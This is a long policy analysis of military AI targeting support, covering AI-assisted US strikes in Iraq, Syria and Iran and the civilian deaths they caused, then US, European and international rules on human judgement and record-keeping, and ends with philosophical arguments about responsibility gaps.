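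### The 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was unusually open for a military official about the use of AI. She said afterwards that machine learning had helped to narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*.

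A strike that hit a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his brother, was metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that the US military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a Centcom spokesperson said a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

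Airwars calls these statements apparently contradictory, but both could be true if nobody recorded which strikes used AI. If the files had no place to note the use of AI, an investigator would find no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says none examined the technology used to choose the target.

The public evidence shows that AI helped with the set of strikes and that the military accepted responsibility for at least one civilian death, but not that AI helped select the car or that a software error killed al-Rawi. Some details are also uncertain. An earlier Airwars assessment describes a US report that admitted two civilian deaths that day without distinguishing Iraq from Syria. The assessment also cites one source who listed al-Rawi among a militia's dead, though most sources said he belonged to no armed group.

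If the nomination, the software's output, the weapon and the later casualty report had all carried the same strike number, the journalists' question could have been answered in minutes. The US agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI, according to its former director. If that label stayed with the target file until the strike, the record would show whether AI had contributed. Oversight bodies would still need the software's output and the evidence behind it to find out whether AI had contributed to the mistake.

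The force would also have to keep the record long enough for oversight bodies to use it. The condolence letter was dated almost a year after the strike, and the journalists published their findings more than two years after it. A force that deleted old model versions after twelve months would have lost part of the evidence before the public knew about the case.

The letter to the family did not describe the circumstances of the death. Families of American soldiers can get much more information and still be dissatisfied. In November 2026 the Army briefed relatives of reservists killed by an Iranian drone in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The investigators' report ran to almost 400 heavily redacted pages, and one family's briefing lasted about three hours. Several relatives still felt that nobody had been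 held accountable, because a longer account helps little if it omits the decision they are asking about.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Satellite images show that the building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

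Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told the newspaper that the site still carried its old military classification when staff loaded it into Maven, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. An analyst had reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

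The table compares the main questions with the parts of a decision record that could answer them.

| Question | What is public | Record entry that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired? | UN investigators and, reportedly, the Pentagon's own investigators found that the US did; Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility | Strike order and weapon number |
| How old was the evidence that the site was military? | Images show the school had been separate for about nine years; officials blame outdated intelligence | Age of the evidence for each claim |
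| Had anyone noticed the change? | Officials say an analyst had, in 2019 | Databases not searched |
| Did AI propose the school? | Officials say Maven received a site that was already misclassified and recommended it | Software version, inputs and output |
| Did anyone override a warning? | Press reports say commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Flag, name and reason |
| Did a civilian-harm specialist review the site? | Officials say none did | List of reviewers and time spent |

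The analyst's note is the hardest case for the scheme. A record that copied only what Maven had used would have omitted it and might have made the file look complete. A list of the databases that staff did not search would have pointed an investigator to the note. The list might also have prompted a reviewer to search them before the strike, but this is far from certain because the officials describe planners under heavy pressure to finish.

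If the officials' account is right, the case also shows why "Did AI cause it?" is too narrow a question. People had mislabeled the building, and the software carried that label into a list that staff could now assemble in minutes instead of hours. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. The person says it has already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published test results.

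Reports of the death toll from the Minab school strike differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Tehran Times' *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* gives 156, including at least 120 children. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also gives 168, including 123 children, based on Iranian state television. *Iran's military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, gives 175. The figures for children vary less than the totals. A published list of names, with later deaths from wounds marked separately, would help resolve the remaining differences.

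In September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. It said the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Iran's vice president for legal affairs said in November that Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, although some of the lawsuits were still being registered.

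The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon would still decide when the report is complete. By 22 November, the Pentagon had not said why the missiles hit the school, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), another summary of The Atlantic's reporting.

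### The inspector general's review

Records of individual strikes help only if a force has people to read them. According to Just Security, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022 after press reports on botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, published in May 2026, assesses how far the department had carried out the plan. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department.

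The inspector general found that the Pentagon had made progress until early 2025, when it began shutting down parts of the programme, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Two senior officials had proposed major changes, and funding and activities ended even though Hegseth never announced a decision on the proposals. The programme's steering committee stopped meeting, and its staff left or moved to other work. The programme had fully met none of its 11 main objectives by the end of 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, which summarises The Intercept's coverage.

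The Pentagon stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm, which is the finding most relevant to decision records. On the day the report was published, the commander of the war with Iran said that the US could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the database could have helped to corroborate them. Without such a system, the hospital's list of two dead residents might never reach the file on the warehouse, and the outcome entry would continue to record no visible bodies.

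Some critics think the inspector general's report was too mild. The former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called it a "whitewash" that played down how thoroughly officials had dismantled the work. The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom's own civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one, and that specialists did not review the Minab site partly because planners chose not to involve them. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

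Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department has developed an AI assistant to speed up some of the remaining work. If staff use such a tool to judge reports of civilian deaths, it will need decision records too, since an error could wrongly close a case. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, and that the reaction to later civilian deaths could bring some of it back.

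### Cost, security and defensive records

Software can fill in most of the ammunition-store record, including the age of the evidence, the model version, the settings and the minutes on screen. This limits the paperwork for officers, who may object that they have no time for it in a war. People need to add only their reasons and anything they learned outside the system, and troops under fire could do this later. At four minutes per decision, these additions would take 67 hours for 1,000 targets, compared with 500 hours for half-hour reviews of the same targets. With 20 gigabytes of images and video each, 1,000 records would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard disks.

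The security objection is stronger. An enemy who stole the archive would learn which sources the force relies on, which thresholds it uses and where its software fails. The force can reduce the damage by encrypting the records, keeping informants' names in a separate file and limiting who can search the whole collection. It already has to protect target files and intelligence reports in similar ways. Still, keeping everything about a decision in one place makes a single leak worse. A force may reasonably leave some material in its original system and store only its hash in the record. An investigator who was granted access could then check the original against the hash.

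Requiring detailed records may also lead people to write with later legal scrutiny in mind. A commander could paste safe standard wording into the field for reasons and discuss the real doubts by telephone. An analyst might flag every target to avoid blame, which would give reviewers too many false alarms to check. It would help to record more facts automatically, such as the age of an image, and ask for fewer written statements, because officers cannot easily slant facts recorded this way.

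Some countries let civil aviation pilots report their mistakes confidentially and protect them from certain penalties if the mistake was honest. A force could do the same for an analyst who admits to not recording the call. It could not extend that protection to suspected war crimes without violating its duty to investigate them, so an officer with the most to hide would still have a reason to leave details out of the record. The machine's log, the weapon count and the hospital's list are most useful in such cases because they do not depend on the officer's account.

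## What laws and policies now require

Most rules on military AI require a less complete record than the one for the ammunition store. The law of armed conflict binds the officer who approves a strike, whatever software the staff used. But governments have written most of their special rules for weapons, and these usually don't cover a program that only recommends targets.

The rules also differ in what they require. Some specify what a person must know or be able to do before and during an attack, while others specify what records a force must keep so that outsiders can check the attack afterwards. In early December 2026, the proposals that came closest to requiring both human judgement and records for decision support were in the American defence bill, which had not become law.

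### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and is best known for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets an operator has selected, as many guided missiles do. The directive can therefore cover a missile without covering the program used to pick its target.

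The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong" about the original 2012 directive. The 2023 revision did not add such a requirement. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch on an autonomous weapon, but the directive leaves open whether that is enough.

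The word "appropriate" allows the standard to vary with the situation. A ship's defensive gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners may study a bridge for weeks, and one fixed standard would suit neither. But as Liang points out, the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An officer who reviews a target for twenty seconds cannot tell from the phrase whether that is too little, and neither can an inspector general who later reads the log.

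Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process for these weapons. But it called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

In April 2026, American targeting doctrine moved further from case-by-case approval by describing future AI that initiates actions while people monitor them, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit this for weapons, and it has no rule for software that starts an earlier step, such as sending a drone to look at a warehouse or adding the building to a target list.

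### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

The memorandum gives few instructions about what the new directive should contain. The AI systems the directive covers must respect the chain of command, and the directive must fit the administration's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". Its closest equivalent is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to observe a system's operation and results, and to "take corrective action" where necessary.

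That definition is weaker than it sounds because a system could meet it even if a person intervened only after the harm was done. Suppose software sends an armed drone to bomb the warehouse, and an officer watching the video sees that families were sheltering there and cancels the next strike. The officer has monitored the outcome and taken corrective action, but too late to protect the families. The law of armed conflict would still apply to the strike, but the memorandum's test would not have required anyone to check the building first.

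The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum mentions foreign civilians only in its opening, where it describes AI as a way to carry out precise operations with less harm to them.

The White House wants to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Although this clause wasn't written for investigators, it might help them, because a force that has to approve each update should at least know which version was running at the time of a strike. The clause also seeks to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading their products, and the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In a client note, *National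 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their models.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups the memorandum with an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees a "more cautious, custodial stance". Crowell & Moring think the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Both readings are possible, because the administration can tighten control over AI companies while loosening the limits on its own forces. The new directive will show which of those limits the administration keeps.

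### "Ultimate human responsibility" in the Senate bill

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put much of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove it alone. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill includes standards for human judgement, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The bill would also set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed", and Liang reports that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

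Section 1647 matters most for targeting. According to Just Security, it covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, so it could apply to a system like Maven. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill defines this as the ability to do the following:

- "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system";
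- ensure compliance with American and international law;
- "understand the operational context of the weapon system".

This is more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the drafters seem to have had a weapon in mind. An operator can stop a drone that is about to bomb a warehouse, but a program that recommends the warehouse as a target uses no force itself, so it is unclear what an officer would have to be able to terminate. The officer can reject the recommendation, but the staff using Lavender could also reject recommendations, and the dispute in that case is over whether they had the time and information to do it sensibly.

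The definition also concerns what people are able to do, so a force could satisfy it by installing a stop button and training everyone to use it, then still send its reviewers more targets than they can examine. Training provisions elsewhere in the Senate bill would help somewhat by teaching operators to question, override and disengage military AI. Section 1647 would also have the Pentagon assign each system to one of two tiers, according to how much human judgement it needs to limit the danger to American personnel and civilians. The effect on decision support would depend largely on which tier the Pentagon chose for software that nominates targets.

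The bill would require systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", in Liang's summary. For the warehouse, the data would include the intercepted call, the satellite image and presumably their dates. "Logic" is harder to interpret. An old program might nominate any building with army trucks at the door and a mention of shells in an intercept, and a force could record that rule in one line. A neural network has no such rule to record. The force could keep the model and its settings, which an investigator could test, or it could keep an explanation that a language model wrote, which may leave out what actually produced the answer. Either might count as "logic", but the model would be much more useful to an investigator.

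The Senate bill would also create a repository for AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be useful to engineers, but someone has to classify an event as a failure before it is recorded. If the Pentagon agreed with Palantir that Maven was not at fault in the strike on the school in Minab, it could leave the strike out, even though investigators would learn a great deal from the case.

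The bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, even though the department's budget request this year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep the use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command. The bill would also prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Unlike an earlier proposal from Senator Elissa Slotkin, it would not let the defense secretary waive the ban. The ban's strength again depends on the undefined word "appropriate".

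### The House bill and the separate proposals

The House bill is less detailed but covers decision support more clearly. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would require another update to Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security, the new version would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. That would seem to include software that nominates the warehouse as a target, ranks it or forecasts four civilian deaths.

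Section 1524 then lists subjects the Pentagon must address, including human responsibility, intervention, testing, training, auditability and traceability, but lets the department decide what to say about them. The department could write strong rules under this section or cover every subject in a page of general statements. Combining the House's description of which systems to cover with the Senate's more specific duties would fix a weakness in each.

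Several senators offered their own bills before the committee wrote its text. The table compares the main clauses on judgement and records, based on summaries by Just Security and Liang.

| Proposal | Human judgement | Records | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Ability to supervise, intervene, ensure legality and understand the context | Target-selection data and logic; repository of failures | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting |
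| House defence bill, section 1524 | Pentagon to set rules on responsibility and intervention | Pentagon to set rules on auditability and traceability | Weapons, and software that supports or influences decisions on force |
| Kelly bill | "Ultimate human responsibility", supported by training and design | Records relating to targeting decisions | Mainly weapon systems |
| Schiff bill | A designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Repositories for incidents and system failures | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
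| Gillibrand bill | Accountable people for each high-consequence use | Documentation and audit mechanisms | High-consequence AI, including target recommendation |

Senator Mark Kelly's clause is the most useful of these for investigating a particular strike, because it would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions, including the Minab file, even if nobody had reported a software failure. The clause would help less if the Pentagon interpreted "relating to targeting decisions" as covering only the final approval, because it would then not have to keep the analyst's 2019 note or the options the software had filtered out.

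Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions. This matters in cases like the car strike in Iraq, where the military could not say whether AI had been involved. The bill would also have operators assess whether a system's output complies with the law, and would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. A detector that finds tanks on an empty range could do much worse in a town full of tractors. The phrase "class of engagements" is the weak point, because a commander who accepts responsibility for a hundred strikes in advance may know little about any one of them.

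Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, which contains the referral clause discussed earlier, requires documentation for high-consequence uses of AI. For decision support, this makes more sense than a requirement tied to weapons, because a wrong recommendation can kill people regardless of the weapon used.

As Just Security points out, none of the Senate proposals systematically requires an assessment of a new AI system's risks to civilians before forces use it, or a review of civilian harm to which AI contributed. The proposals focus mainly on malfunctions. A program that works as designed but proposes targets faster than anyone can check them might never produce an incident for the repository.

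### Where the American bills stand

The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The Senate's bill, S. 4784, passed committee by 18 votes to 9 but stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate fell short at 50 to 46. Democrats blocked the motion over Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's total cost, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have.

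The leaders of the two armed services committees have been negotiating a joint text without waiting for the full Senate to act. They were still negotiating when Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. By 2 December the talks were in their final stretch, and party leaders were considering attaching the bill to one that would keep the government funded after 11 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Section 1647, section 1524 or both could still be dropped from the joint text, and the president would have to sign whatever remains.

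Both bills expire if Congress does not finish work on them by 3 January 2027. That would delay the AI rules but might not weaken them, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, whose proposal with Chris Coons supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Outside groups have kept pressing for rules in the current bill. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the bill to include "robust guardrails".

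### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain also relies on policy. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence ruled out systems that use lethal force without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase nearly as open to interpretation as the American one. Its rules for AI projects, published in 2024 as JSP 936, apply throughout defence, so they cover decision support as well as weapons. They set out how teams should assess and manage risk while building and using a system. A ministry can change such rules without asking Parliament.

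Australia has described human control as something that builds up over a weapon's whole life. A paper it gave other governments in 2019 lists layers of control that include legal review, design, training, rules of engagement and the decision to use the weapon. This is realistic because an officer with ninety seconds to decide depends on the earlier work of testers and trainers. It also makes it easier for responsibility to become unclear. If each layer relies on the others, a tester may assume the officer will catch an error that the officer assumes the tester has removed. The list would also give little help to an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide and whose coalition partner works to a different standard.

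The European Union's AI Act sets exact record-keeping duties, which the American bills lack, but these duties do not cover armed forces. Once the relevant provisions apply, high-risk civilian systems must log events automatically, and their suppliers and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the logs must also show when somebody used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. With some exceptions, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

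The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It may require two people to confirm a match when a police force uses AI to find a suspect, but it sets no requirements for an army that uses a similar system to find a target. The EU excluded military uses because defence is mainly the responsibility of member states and because the law of armed conflict is better suited to governing lethal force than product law is. Those are good reasons not to apply the Act to warfare, but they do not justify an army keeping worse records than a police force.

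Even the Act's six-month minimum would be too short for military investigations, since Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family waited almost a year for its condolence letter.

### Weapons reviews and the Political Declaration

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is older than all of these policies. It requires a state party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

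Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare, but the text does not settle whether decision-support software counts as one. Software that picks which buildings a commander will consider has more effect on who dies than many weapons do, so a state that takes the purpose of Article 36 seriously has good reason to review it. A government that would rather skip the review can argue that the software is an office tool, or that maps and radios also help an army attack and nobody asks for a legal review of each new one.

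An Article 36 review also happens before use and concerns the system in general. In the fictional record for the ammunition store, the program that combined sources had received an update nine days before the strike. If the lawyers had reviewed only the previous version, their approval would not show that the updated version was sound. Article 36 does not say how large a change calls for another review, and it does not require states to publish their findings.

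The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision support. States that endorse it agree to train personnel to understand a system's limits and be less prone to automation bias. They also agree that their own defence staff should be able to audit a system's methods, data sources and documentation. Such an audit would show how engineers built the image model, but not what a commander saw at 1.26 a.m. before releasing a flagged case. The declaration is not legally binding, which is partly why dozens of governments were willing to endorse it.

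UN member states also exchanged views on military AI in June 2026. That subject is broad enough to include decision support, but the exchange created no duties, and the formal talks in Geneva cover a narrower topic.

### The Geneva review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

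The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and allows them to recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

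About 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Seven of them, led by Brazil and Austria among others, proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single government can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Not all 163 necessarily want a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a political text.

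A treaty on autonomous weapons would fill a gap in the law, but it would probably not cover Maven or Lavender. Negotiators define autonomous weapons by their ability to select and attack targets without human intervention. If the warehouse program waits for an officer to click "approve", a treaty built on that definition would not cover it, however little the officer knew. The treaty could even give a force a reason to keep a hurried human in the process, since one click would exempt the system. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring that the person have enough time and information to make a real choice, but they would then have to agree on how much is enough.

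### Flexibility, a treaty or a moratorium

The general law of armed conflict has not produced the specifics that reviewers and investigators need. A commander cannot work out from the word "feasible" how many targets one analyst can check in a shift, and the flexible policies meant to supply such details mostly leave them open too. Governments that oppose new binding rules still have a reasonable argument. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians by any means, and technology changes faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. A ban written for today's systems might block a future one that would spare people, and a state that obeyed the ban could lose to one that did not.

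The Red Cross wants binding prohibitions on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. This would still let a ship shoot down missiles automatically but would rule out a drone that hunts for people by itself. After the conference, the Red Cross regretted that states had missed an opportunity to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The UN human rights office warns that unless states prohibit such weapons, they could reach armed groups and criminal organisations.

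Another option is a moratorium, meaning a halt until adequate rules exist. Its advantage is that a government would have to justify a system before using it, whereas now families and journalists have to prove that the system went wrong, usually without seeing any records. A moratorium on autonomous weapons alone would leave targeting software in use. Extending it to that software would have forced American planners to prepare the strikes on Iran much more slowly, which critics would count as a benefit and commanders as a danger to their troops. A moratorium would also be hard to verify, because a banned program can run on the same computers as a permitted one.

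For decision support, a narrower requirement seems easier to defend than a complete halt or complete discretion. A government could keep using the software but would lose permission to use any system if it could not show that people had checked the system's targets. This would make record-keeping a condition of use without requiring states to agree first on what autonomy means.

### Details that the texts leave open

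None of these laws, bills and policies sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. Just Security asks how much time, information and independence an operator needs, and whether someone who must validate hundreds of recommendations can exercise independent judgement at all, questions the bills leave open.

Lawmakers may avoid setting a minimum review time because targets differ. Half an hour could be too long for a tank firing on a village and far too short for a person whom software picked out from phone records. Reviewers can also meet a minimum by leaving a file open until the time runs out. Cost is a weaker reason than it seems. Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would take about 213 hours a day, or 27 people working eight-hour shifts across two of the world's best-funded militaries. The first day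 would have needed more people, as would adding a second reviewer, but the militaries could have afforded either.

Congress could also let the Pentagon set a minimum review time for each type of target, and require it to publish those minimums and report how often units fell below them. Commanders would keep their flexibility, and legislators could at least ask why a unit had spent two minutes on cases when the Pentagon's standard was thirty.

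Other gaps concern where and when the rules apply:

- **Early steps.** The bills concentrate on the decision to use force. An officer who approves only the final output may never see the assumptions behind the nomination, and the proposals do not identify the earlier steps at which a person has to check them.
- **Accuracy.** Most of the bills require testing without stating what result is good enough. Slotkin's bill is an exception, since it would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if its error rate were no higher than a trained operator's. That condition would not apply to software that recommends targets.
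- **Force outside armed conflict.** The American proposals refer mainly to the law of armed conflict, but human rights law, which is much stricter about killing, applies elsewhere. Just Security gives the example of US strikes in the Pacific and Caribbean, which have killed more than 200 people suspected of trafficking drugs.
- **Exports.** The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, but it is largely unclear which rules govern transfers of military AI to other forces. A buyer could receive the targeting software without the training, the reviewers or the duty to keep records.

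## Whether an automated system can be morally responsible, and who is if it cannot

Policies on military AI usually require a person to remain responsible for the use of force. This assumes that an officer who relied on software can fairly be held responsible for the result, which some philosophers doubt.

Suppose targeting software nominates a warehouse as an ammunition store, and the commander approves a strike. The warehouse contains no ammunition, and the bomb kills all forty displaced people sleeping there. Someone who asks who is responsible may want to know what caused the deaths, who has to answer for them, who is to blame or who is legally liable.

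### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

Something without a mind can cause harm. The bomb caused the forty deaths, and the software helped to cause them, because nobody would have bombed the warehouse without its nomination.

A person is answerable for a harm when others may demand an explanation from them. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives the example of a rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber will die without help, and everyone knows the rescue is risky. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger both die. The commander has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one.

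Blame requires more. The rescue commander would be blameworthy for sending the rangers out recklessly, for example by ignoring an avalanche warning.

Someone is legally liable when a court can punish them or order them to pay. Liability does not always require blame. For example, an employer may have to pay for damage that a driver causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained the driver carefully.

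People often confuse these meanings of "responsible". Software can cause deaths without being to blame for them, and an officer who is not to blame may still owe the families an explanation.

### Testing a decision support system

Philosophers usually set three conditions for moral responsibility: control over what happens, knowledge of the relevant facts, and the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. In *The responsibility gap*, the computer scientist Matthias (2004) relies on the first two. He argues that a responsible person knows the particular facts surrounding an action and can freely choose among alternatives. The third condition explains why we do not blame a toddler for hitting someone the way we would blame an adult.

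A decision support system influences a strike but does not order it. That alone would not excuse it, because a human intelligence officer who carelessly recommends a target is partly responsible for the strike despite not ordering it.

Whether the system has knowledge depends on how much understanding the word "knowledge" requires. An image model can give the label "ammunition store" a score of 0.81 without understanding what an ammunition store is for.

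The condition about moral reasons is the hardest to meet. A program that ranks buildings by military value will not change its ranking because families have moved in, unless a designer has enabled it to account for that. But a language model may withdraw its recommendation and write a competent paragraph on proportionality if an officer types that families have moved in.

That response could reflect sensitivity to the moral fact or only to the wording. Touchent's experiment gives a reason to doubt the first, because the language of the prompt changed how often one model launched a nuclear strike. But inconsistency alone does not rule out responsibility. The academics whom Statman and colleagues tested also moved their answers towards an irrelevant number, and nobody concludes that they are not responsible for their judgements. People, however, can come to see such an inconsistency as their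 own fault and feel obliged to correct it. Nobody has shown that a language model recognises such an obligation when it writes that it was wrong.

Current systems therefore have influence and, in a thin sense, knowledge, but there is no good evidence that they meet the third condition.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias argued that learning machines would create such gaps. Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He concluded that neither the programmers, nor the commander, nor the machine could fairly be held responsible.

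Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

This premise may give responsibility too much weight. Suppose one weapon kills 100 civilians by mistake and we can blame someone for each death, while another kills ten and we can blame nobody. Many people would choose the second weapon, and so might the civilians. Himmelreich also hesitates to call responsibility gaps a problem in themselves. His definition of a gap seems to cover harm by animals, which we don't usually find troubling in the same way.

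Another premise is that responsibility requires control. Himmelreich points out that several theories reject this. Defenders of "moral luck" hold that people can be responsible for outcomes that chance decides. If two drivers glance at their phones and only one kills a child, that driver is responsible for a death on this view, although both behaved identically. "Tracing" theories hold that people can be responsible for something they could not control if it resulted from an earlier choice that they could control. For example, a drunk driver who cannot brake in time can still be responsible for the crash because they could have refused the drinks.

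The next step is to show that the makers are not responsible. Matthias says that with ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns after delivery fits neither case. His example is an office lift that adapts to passenger traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Systems that learn by trial and error also unavoidably make errors, so a mistake need not mean that anyone programmed the system badly.

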